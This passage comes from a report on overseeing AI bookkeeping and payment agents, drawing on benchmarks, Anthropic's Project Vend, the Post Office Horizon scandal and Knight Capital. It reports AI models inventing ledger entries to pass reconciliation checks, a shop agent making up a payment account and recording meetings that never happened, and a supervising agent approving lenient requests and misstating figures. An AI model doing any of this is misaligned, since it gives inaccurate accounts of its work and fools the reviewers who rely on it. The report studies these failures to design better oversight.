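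She can also use the samples to measure how well the rules work. Emett and colleagues give the example of an expense-monitoring model that a company retrains if its monthly precision or recall falls below a set level. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, which was three of 11 on Tuesday, or 27%. Recall is the share of wrong items that the rules flagged, which was three of four. On Wednesday morning the controller can't calculate recall, because she doesn't know about the cartons.

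After 60 days like Tuesday, she can estimate the rules' recall, which is the share of wrong payments they catch. The rules have caught 180 wrong payments. Her samples cover 1,200 of the 23,340 unflagged payments and have probably turned up about three errors, which suggests about 58 among all the unflagged payments. That would put recall at about 76%. With so few errors found, the real number among unflagged payments could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 170, so recall could be as low as 51% or as high as 94%. To narrow this range before the end of the quarter, she would have to check more than 20 unflagged payments a day.

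The agent's accuracy may also decline slowly, perhaps because suppliers change the layout of their invoices. An increase from one unflagged error a day to two would be very hard to notice in daily samples of 20, but over 60 days she would expect to find about six errors instead of three. Emett and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring alone may miss such a decline. They recommend separate evaluations with old and invented data, independent challenges and simulated attacks. They also suggest tracking how long exceptions wait. The invoice that had waited six days on Tuesday may be an accident, but if the oldest invoice gets older every month, the company has too few people clearing the queue.

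Repeated exceptions can mean that a policy is missing a rule. In Ramp's example, a travel policy doesn't mention seat upgrades, so Ramp's agent sends the expense to a person. The controller then adds a rule that allows upgrades below $200 for certain roles. Ten unclear expenses in a month are probably enough to justify rewriting a policy, though one rarely is.

The controller's attention may slip too, and Emett and colleagues say a separate evaluation should include the people who operate controls. If she cleared 11 flags in 40 minutes in March and clears the same number in four minutes in June, the payments may have become simpler, or she may have stopped opening them. Warnings don't help if nobody acts on them, as the US trading firm Knight Capital learned in 2012. To test her attention, the company could put two or three invented exceptions into the digest each month, without telling her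 which days, and count how many she catches.

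## Experiments in which AI models kept accounts and ran a shop

The four wrong payments in Tuesday's digest are invented. To learn what mistakes agents make, researchers have to give them a job and check the results. In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, had language models keep a company's accounts, and Anthropic had Claude run a shop in its office. The models in both experiments are now out of date, but some of their mistakes also appear in tests from 2026.

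### Closing one company's books, month after month

Closing the books means finishing a month's accounts by coding every transaction, adding accruals, and reconciling the ledger with outside statements. Penrose's test, AccountingBench, used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models with a certified public accountant who had done the same work, according to *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), an article in the Australian trade magazine Public Accountant.

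Members of Penrose's team explained the setup in a Hacker News thread copied on the website frontpage. They loaded the ledger with eight months of earlier transactions so that a model could look up how the company had coded similar costs. The model could search the database and write small programs. For each month, it had to compare an account's ledger balance with its statement balance and identify the transactions that explained any difference, such as card receipts that hadn't reached the bank yet. It began the next month without the previous month's conversation, but it could look up its earlier decisions.

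After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but later the overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Early mistakes made the later months harder. One team member described a bank account whose opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended either to do nothing about such a gap or to make a quick first pass through the new month without removing duplicates, so the following month started off even worse. The team cleared the conversation every month, so its length can't fully explain the decline.

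The models also made ordinary mistakes in categorizing transactions. Claude booked a hosting cost as a software subscription, but this company counts hosting as part of the cost of what it sells. One commenter objected that no outside accountant could know that without asking. The team replied that the earlier transactions showed the right treatment and that the models often, but not always, followed them.

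Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse than the published one. The test also covered only one company, so the 15% is a poor forecast for other companies.

### Entries invented to make the totals agree

The models kept passing the reconciliation checks while their books got worse. Penrose found that Claude and xAI's Grok would keep trying until they got past a check, sometimes by inventing a transaction and sometimes by pulling in an unrelated one of the right size. A commenter on frontpage quoted a log in which the agent noted that the sign errors were getting too complex and continued, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

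Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The team had explicitly told the models not to do it. A team member said the instruction made the behaviour less frequent at first, but the models eventually stopped following it.

Suppose a customer pays the example company $1,200 in October, and the agent records the payment twice, the second time against another invoice that the customer hasn't paid. The ledger now shows $1,200 more cash than the bank does. The agent invents a purchase of office supplies instead of looking for the duplicate.

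| October | Bank statement | Ledger before | Ledger with the invented entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Customer's payment | +$1,200 | +$1,200 | +$1,200 |
| The same payment again | none | +$1,200 | +$1,200 |
| Pallets | −$9,400 | −$9,400 | −$9,400 |
| "Office supplies" | none | none | −$1,200 |
| Closing balance | $41,800 | $43,000 | $41,800 |

The closing balances agree, but the books now contain two errors instead of one. The company's costs are $1,200 too high, so its profit is $1,200 too low. Its records also show that the customer has paid an invoice that is still owed, so nobody will ask for the money. Deleting the duplicate would also have brought the ledger to $41,800, so a reviewer can't tell the honest correction from the false one by looking at the total.

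Comparing the ledger with the bank statement line by line would expose the problem, because neither the second receipt nor the office supplies appears on the statement. Some genuine entries also take a few days to appear, so the controller should then ask for documents. There is no supplier's invoice for the office supplies, and the customer's records would show one invoice still unpaid.

An invented entry is harder to find when it covers a real withdrawal. Suppose a thief uses the agent's login to send himself $1,200, and the ledger doesn't record it. If the agent then invents a $1,200 delivery of cartons to fill the gap, even a line-by-line comparison of amounts will find no discrepancy, because the bank and the ledger both show $1,200 going out. The controller would have to check who received the money or ask the warehouse whether the cartons arrived. If the agent had left the $1,200 unexplained,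 the gap might have been the first sign of the theft.

Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave like this. Several Hacker News commenters disagreed, and one said the practice is called a plug. People do use plugs, but a bookkeeper who posts $1,200 to an account called "unexplained differences" at least leaves the problem where a reviewer can see it. A company could let its agent do the same, so it can close the month's books without inventing a purchase.

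Since a written instruction didn't stop the models, the accounting system should refuse any expense entry that lacks the number of a stored invoice. The digest should also list every entry the agent posts during a reconciliation, because readers can't spot an invented entry from the totals alone.

### How 2026 models do at bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, built it with Ramp. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks about ten invented companies, including reconciliations, accruals and data entry. The tasks have about 14 pass-or-fail criteria on average, and each of nine models attempted every task eight times.

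Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right even once in eight attempts. None got more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) right in all eight attempts. This last figure matters more to a company, because it usually asks its agent to do a job once.

The experts planted contradictions in the companies' files, and Benchek and colleagues selected material on which three leading models had already scored poorly, so these percentages don't mean that an agent would get nearly half of all carton invoices wrong. The researchers also left out tasks that require asking someone a question, which a careful bookkeeper does often.

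When the top three models failed, they had usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. None of their 74 failures came from trouble using the software. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The example company's agent could make the same mistake with rule 7 if a supplier mentioned in an email that the manager had agreed to a new bank account.

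In a practice task from the same test, two totals matched but were both wrong, even though no entry had been invented. A law firm pays some costs on its clients' behalf and expects to get them back, so it should record them as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared the firm's list of these costs with the matching account in the general ledger. Both stood at $0.00, and the model concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment, but the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money. It did catch a $2,950 labelling mistake, which a reviewer might have taken as a sign of care.

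Other tests suggest that models have improved at small, separate jobs. The accounting software company Digits tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions and found that no general-purpose model coded more than 70% of them correctly, Public Accountant reported in October 2025. In a later Digits test, the best general-purpose model scored 87%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model that scored 87% had extra help, but much of the gain is probably real.

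DualEntry, another accounting software company, has repeated one test during 2026. The best of 19 models scored 77.3% in an early round, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By August, Grok had taken the lead, but no model had reached 85%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). In the April round, models scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but much lower on the month-end close, ERP News reported. DualEntry lists only 12 questions for the close, so a single answer moves that score by about eight points. Both companies sell systems meant to make up for the weaknesses of general models, so they have a reason to publicise those weaknesses.

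None of these tests repeats the hardest part of AccountingBench, which is that a model has to work with its own mistakes from the month before. Benchek and colleagues froze each invented company at one month-end. A 2026 model would very likely start the year more accurately than the models Penrose tested, but a company that leaves an agent in charge of a ledger also needs to know whether the books would still become less accurate by December, which is an open question.

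### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, stocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes of its balances and expected cash flow because the full history was too long for the model to handle at once.

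The shop lost money, and its net worth fell most steeply after staff started asking for tungsten cubes as a joke. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, quoted prices without checking what they had cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

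Claudius also missed chances to make a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius's notes were also unreliable. It described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. A day later it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer who would deliver orders in person. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, with Anthropic's security team, at which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. A reviewer who had only those notes would have found a neat explanation attributed to the security team.

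### What improved the shop

By December 2025, when Anthropic published its second *Project Vend* report, the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. It had also grown to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the better models.

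In *APEX-Accounting*, by contrast, switching to software modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The models in that test mostly had the documents they needed but drew the wrong conclusions from them, whereas a shopkeeper who can't see what the stock cost will do much better once given the figure.

Adding a supervisor worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, a second agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price, so a digest that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement and missed the money lost through refunds and store credits. Anthropic suspects that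 the business may have recovered in spite of the manager. Irina Berkon's warning about two agents with the same weaknesses fits this case.

The manager also wrote progress reports. One gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, and the $63.55 error was easy to miss in a cheerful message about building an empire. The manager may have taken its figures from different moments, but a spreadsheet formula would have subtracted them correctly.

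Claudius still had no access to a payment system in this phase, so every purchase required a person. The improved results therefore come from an agent with less authority than the example company's agent.

### What the records showed and what people had to point out

The shop's records made its losses easy to see. Anyone who compared the price of a metal cube with its cost could tell that the shop was selling at a loss, and Anthropic could count the discounts, refunds and free items. Stored messages also revealed some odd behaviour that no customer saw. For example, staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its manager had messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence".

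People caught other errors because they knew facts that weren't in the records. A customer told Claudius that its $3.00 Coke Zero stood next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. The sales records would have shown only that the drink sold slowly. A real employee of Andon Labs pointed out that Sarah didn't exist. In the second phase, Claudius and its manager were ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The deal would have looked excellent in a log because it had a clear price, quoted suppliers and the manager's approval.

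Claudius also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, and a colleague had to explain that the wage was below California's minimum and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. The made-up payment account is more serious for a finance department. If a customer sends $1,200 to an account that doesn't belong to the company, the money never appears on the company's bank statement, and the first person to notice is probably the customer, who keeps getting reminders after paying. The example company should treat complaints from suppliers and customers as part of its controls, and the digest should show how many arrived and which payments they concern.

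Anthropic's staff were unusually helpful critics because they sat near the shop, talked to the AI model running it on a shared channel and enjoyed trying to trick it. An ordinary supplier, by contrast, may never mention being overpaid by $200.

Penrose measured the models' balances against an accountant's, and Anthropic reported what its staff happened to notice. Neither experiment compared ways of reviewing an agent's work. The results can help in deciding which errors a digest should check for, but they don't show that a daily digest would find those errors sooner or more often than a monthly reconciliation.

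Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no drop in the quality of the accounts. The result is encouraging for companies that keep accountants in the process, but the accountants in the study worked with the software throughout, which is different from reading a summary the next morning.

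A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *APEX-Accounting*'s invented companies come with a list of every contradiction the experts planted. Researchers could let an agent close the books of one of these companies, then give its work to two groups of controllers. One group would get the full ledger and the other a digest with links to the log. Each group would have an hour, and the researchers would count how many of the agent's errors it found.

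## The Post Office Horizon case: faulty accounting records treated as proof

Penrose could tell that its models' books were wrong by comparing them with an accountant's. The people who ran British post offices had nothing similar. When Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office usually blamed the person in charge, and courts accepted Horizon's figures as evidence. Horizon had no AI in it, but the case is relevant to AI agents because people had to answer for computer records they couldn't fully inspect.

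More than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015, and around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to Rowe's LBC report *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Some went to prison. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the first volume of the public inquiry's final report found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had taken their own lives because of their experiences.

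### How a branch could seem to lose £1,200

The branch managers, known as sub-postmasters, worked under contract to the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling on the software, describes how they accounted for the money in trading periods of four or five weeks. At the start of each period, the cash and stock in the branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every transaction and delivery, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have at the end.

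Suppose a branch starts a period with £20,000 in cash, takes in £60,000 and pays out £55,000. It should have £25,000 left. The £60,000 includes a customer's £1,200 bank deposit, made just before the screen froze. Horizon recorded the deposit, but an engineer at the software supplier thinks it was lost and adds it again remotely. Horizon now shows that the branch should have £26,200. The sub-postmaster counts £25,000, so she appears to have lost £1,200.

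Her count is a reconciliation. It correctly shows that two records disagree, but it can't show which one is wrong. The Post Office told the court that shortfalls came from carelessness, fault or crime by the sub-postmasters. It described Horizon as robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause.

Even if Horizon had been very reliable overall, that argument would have been weak. Suppose 10,000 branches each handle 500 transactions a day for 300 days a year, and the software gets only one transaction in a million wrong. It would still make 1,500 errors a year. If theft by sub-postmasters also causes 1,500 shortfalls a year, then a shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft, unless there is other evidence. The Post Office needed to know how often the software caused shortfalls compared with other causes, which a low error rate per transaction doesn't show.

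Horizon could also go wrong in many places. Fraser explains that branches sold stamps, paid out benefits and took utility bill payments for many hundreds of outside organisations, and that each client needed its own software, both at the counter and behind it. Horizon was originally designed for a joint project with the government department that pays benefits. The department withdrew, and the Post Office kept adding products to what remained.

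### Changes made from outside the branch

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. The court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the sub-postmasters' barristers, reports that the court ruled for their clients.

The two sides had agreed in advance on the questions the court should answer, several of which are worth asking about any accounting system. One was whether the Post Office or Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts, make software fixes that might affect the accounts, or rebuild a branch's transaction data. For each of these, the court had to consider whether it could happen without the sub-postmaster's knowledge and, separately, without her consent. If an engineer phones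 to say that he is about to add a deposit, she knows about the change but may not have agreed to it. Other questions were whether Horizon restricted this access, whether it logged each use, and how often anyone had used it.

Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, although the Post Office had denied this for years. In the original version of Horizon, some of these changes could look as if someone at the branch had made them. In the £1,200 example, the sub-postmaster would then see two deposits from her counter and have no way to show that she took only one.

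Support engineers sometimes have a good reason to change a branch's accounts. If a power cut interrupts a transaction, for example, the branch can't always complete or cancel it itself. The engineer should leave the original entry alone and add a separate one under his own name, with the number of the fault he is fixing. The branch's report would then show a deposit at 11:20 from counter 1 and another at 15:45 from a named engineer. The sub-postmaster could object the same afternoon, while the customer still remembered how much she had paid in.

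A tamper-evident log wouldn't replace this rule. If the engineer made the entry under the branch's identity, a hash would prove only that nobody had changed the entry since.

Many large companies still have this weakness, as KPMG's review of Indian audit reports showed. An AI agent makes the problem slightly worse because it adds another identity that people can use. Suppose an engineer at the example company's software supplier signs in as the accounts-payable agent to fix a stuck payment and types the wrong account number. The log would attribute the mistake to the agent, and the company might spend a week testing the language model for an error the engineer made. The supplier's engineers need their own logins, and the daily digest should list everything they changed.

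### What each party could see

The invented £1,200 deposit looks different depending on whose records a person reads.

| Who | What their records show | What they would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-postmaster | One receipt for £1,200, £25,000 in cash, and a Horizon report with two deposits | Something is wrong with Horizon, but she can't say what |
| The Post Office | Two deposits from the branch's counter and a £1,200 shortfall | The sub-postmaster lost or took the money |
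| Fujitsu | The frozen screen, the engineer's session and the entry he added | The second deposit came from the engineer |
| The customer's bank | One deposit of £1,200 | Nothing is wrong |

Either of the last two records would settle the matter. The bank's record is especially valuable because it comes from outside Horizon. One of the agreed questions was how, if at all, Horizon compared its transactions with outside data. Fujitsu's record would also show how the error happened, if the engineer's session had left a trace.

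But neither record helps unless somebody looks at it. Fujitsu held audit data that the Post Office could obtain through ARQ requests, for which Fujitsu charged. One sub-issue for the court was whether the charges had inhibited the Post Office from requesting data. They plausibly could have. For example, if a set of data costs £400 and the disputed amount is £1,200, a manager with a tight budget may decide that the ordinary report is good enough. The sub-postmaster would bear the consequences, because she has to repay the shortfall.

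The court also had to compare the data and reports that the Post Office and the sub-postmasters could each use to find the cause of a shortfall. A fair system would let both sides investigate, since a sub-postmaster who can see the size of a shortfall but not its cause can only recount the cash.

One sub-postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, said in an earlier trial in the same litigation that the Post Office had promised her MP "a full investigation" into her shortfalls. In the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge says that, on the material before him, the investigation appeared to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not accept that this was an investigation in any normal sense. In the £1,200 example, the same assurance could be true of the computer at the counter, because the engineer made the mistake.

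Getting better answers took a great deal of effort. The hearings on the software ran from March to July 2019, and the two IT experts alone gave evidence for two court weeks. A sub-postmaster who owed £1,200 could not have paid for hearings like these by herself.

### What the inquiry has still to report

The judgment dealt with the software and left largely open who knew about its faults and when. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams is examining this. Its first volume, published in July 2025, mostly covers the harm to victims and their compensation, but according to The Independent it also concludes that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty.

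The other five volumes will cover Horizon from its beginnings to 2026. In July 2026, Williams said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were "some months away" and that he would publish them together. Before publishing, he has to warn the people and organisations he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The volumes were still unpublished in late November, when Rowe reported that the police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution.

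By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is an average of roughly £120,000 each. Checking the disputed branches would almost certainly have cost less than the compensation, whatever Fujitsu charged for audit data.

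### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti explained this requirement in Parliament (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

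*The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says this requirement became difficult to meet as computer evidence became more common. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, reviewed the rule in 1997, and Parliament repealed it on the commission's recommendation. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

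The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if the defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. For many kinds of evidence, that is probably a modest demand on the defendant. Without the presumption, a trial over a stolen bicycle might have to stop while an engineer certified the clock in the shop's till.

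That requirement is much harder to meet when the accuser or its supplier holds all the evidence about faults. The sub-postmaster in the £1,200 example would have to show that Horizon may have gone wrong, but the proof is in Fujitsu's log, which she can't read. She might ask the court to order its disclosure, but she would have to know roughly what to ask for, and she doesn't know that an engineer touched her accounts.

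A group of lawyers and computing experts sent reform proposals to the Ministry of Justice in November 2020, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a post from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes an amendment to a data bill, proposed in 2024. The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption about computer reliability in January 2025 but doesn't appear to have published a response.

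In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that a lone defendant couldn't look inside the "black box". She withdrew the amendment after the debate and proposed a different one in March. According to Hansard, this one would remove the presumption and require court rules that give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The rules would also set out the factors for judging the evidence's reliability and weight. Lord Keen, a Conservative, supported the new amendment and mentioned both the growing use of AI and the Post Office scandal.

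The presumption still applied when the Lords held that debate. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that the minister Lord Stockwood has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", a phrase that leaves the outcome unclear.

The March version seems better than the old section 69. Under the old rule, a prosecutor could have called a witness from the supplier to say that the system was working, and the court might have believed him. Mrs Stubbs got only that kind of assurance. A right to challenge the evidence is stronger, provided that the defendant can obtain the list of known faults and the log of outside changes. Without those, the defendant would have little idea what to ask.

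The presumption covers computer evidence in general, so it would probably apply to an AI agent's ledger and log. If a company prosecuted an employee over a missing payment, the court could begin by presuming that these records were reliable, even if the agent had invented the entry.

### What an accused employee needs to see

Suppose the $9,400 pallet payment went to a thief, and the example company accuses the accounts-payable manager of helping him. The log shows her approval at 14:31, but she says she was at lunch. The digest is no help to her, because its line for the payment only repeats the approval recorded in the log.

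She needs the log entries around the approval, including which device sent it, and she needs to know whether a supplier's engineer or an administrator used the approval system that afternoon. If an engineer was testing it at 14:30 and could approve payments in other people's names, that would be a much better lead than her memory of lunch.

The company should give her a free copy before she has to repay money or answer a formal accusation. A read-only export is enough, so the company doesn't need to make her an administrator.

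If a company lets an accused employee read the log, she could, if guilty, use it to prepare a story or learn how to avoid the next check. She might also see other people's bank details. Neither risk justifies relying on records that only the accuser can read. The company can manage the first by saving a sealed copy before it says anything to her, so that she can't alter the evidence. To protect bank details, it can mask account numbers unrelated to the dispute and let an independent accountant read anything too sensitive to hand over.

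She also needs to know about errors the company has already found. One of the agreed questions in the Horizon case was whether the system itself alerted sub-postmasters to bugs. Suppose the example company learns that its approval system sometimes attached approvals to the wrong payments between 1 and 15 September. Every log extract from that period should carry a notice giving the dates, the software versions and the kind of mistake. Otherwise, an auditor or a court could read an approval that looks valid without knowing the company had reason to doubt it.

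All large software has bugs, and a long list of cosmetic ones would be useless to her, so the company can limit the notice to faults that could change an amount, a payee, an account, a time or the name of the person responsible. It will also need a contract that requires the supplier to report such faults, because a supplier that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about them.

Finally, a company that has dismissed, sued or prosecuted somebody based on an automated record should keep that record, and the list of known faults, for as long as the person might still want to challenge the decision. A sub-postmaster convicted in 2001 waited 18 years for the High Court's judgment on Horizon. Under a rule like India's eight-year minimum for keeping records, the Post Office could have deleted the relevant entries in 2009.

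## Knight Capital: warning emails that nobody acted on

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software at Knight Capital, a US firm that traded shares for customers and for itself, caused 97 automated emails to be sent to employees. Nobody acted on them before the stock market opened, and the fault cost the firm more than $460 million. The employees had access to these emails, whereas the sub-postmasters couldn't read the records that might have cleared them. Like Horizon, Knight's software had no AI in it.

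The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100, and the program had to stop once it had bought all 1,000. An old feature called Power Peg had used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

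In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old code's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened at 09:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. The server kept sending orders for 100 shares after the customer's 1,000 had been bought. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

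In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Getting out of these positions produced the loss.

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. A digest at 09:00 the next day would have arrived almost 23 hours after the trading stopped, and even an hourly report, first due at 10:30, would have been too late.

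### What the emails said

From about 08:01 that morning, orders for pre-market trading triggered emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 09:30 the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees.

The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. The wording didn't help either, because an employee who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier might have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring. Knight could hardly have programmed a message for a mistake it hadn't foreseen, but it could have sent any repeated SMARS error to an engineer's phone.

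According to the SEC, including the emails in Knight's monitoring "could have prevented" the disaster. Prevention still seems uncertain, because someone would have had to understand the message and find the eighth server within 89 minutes. If the same employees received dozens of harmless emails on ordinary days, ignoring them was usually sensible.

Knight didn't use the emails after the market opened either. While the faulty orders continued, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. All 97 emails named Power Peg, so an engineer who had read them might have looked for that old code first.

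### The controls that were missing

Unread emails were only one of the failures. The table pairs the main controls the SEC found missing with equivalents for the example company's payment agent.

| What Knight lacked | What it could have done | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician's check of the new code | Found the missed server | A second person checks each change to the agent's instructions |
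| A retest of Power Peg after the 2005 change | Found that the counter no longer worked | The company reruns test payments after every software change |
| A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Shown that SMARS was trading far more than customers had asked for | The payment system compares each payment with an unpaid invoice |
| A limit on the firm's total exposure that blocked further orders | Stopped the trading early | The bank enforces the daily cap |
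| Instructions for handling a serious fault | Told staff when to disconnect SMARS | The controller and a deputy can both switch the agent off |

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account and noticed that something was wrong. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

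The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to react, even if the screen had been accurate.

Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The example company would make the same mistake if it fixed the retry that caused Tuesday's $1,450 duplicate payment but didn't check what the agent does when other requests time out.

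The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times as large.

### Why people stop checking

Alert fatigue happens when people receive so many harmless warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them. A controller could suffer from both if her digest flagged too many good payments and the agent was usually right about the rest.

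Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, review earlier research showing that reliable automation leads people to monitor it less. They credit Bainbridge with the older argument that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need when it fails.

In their own experiment, the researchers had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use an AI agent to write short programs. They planted a silent defect in some of the agent's work, so that the code passed the checks provided but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

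A controller's stated confidence in the agent's payments is therefore weak evidence that she checked them properly. The time participants spent on a task was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while more experience with AI agents didn't help. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern still suggests that the digest should go to someone who could do the agent's accounting herself, rather than to whoever knows the AI tool best.

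*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of a much larger group, 1,053 paid testers using Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked permission before running commands, and the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

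The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a controller does. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. But the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. A controller who had to approve all 400 of a day's payments would have 350 left after her fiftieth.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so combining both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The company sells the product that includes this check, which is a reason for caution. Simon Willison, a blogger who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11%. The test used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier can look normal.

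Another of Anthropic's figures is more encouraging for digests. Users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes for a whole task. Some of that difference must arise because people can disagree with a plan that isn't dangerous. It may also be easier to consider one substantial decision carefully than 50 small ones.

### What experienced users do

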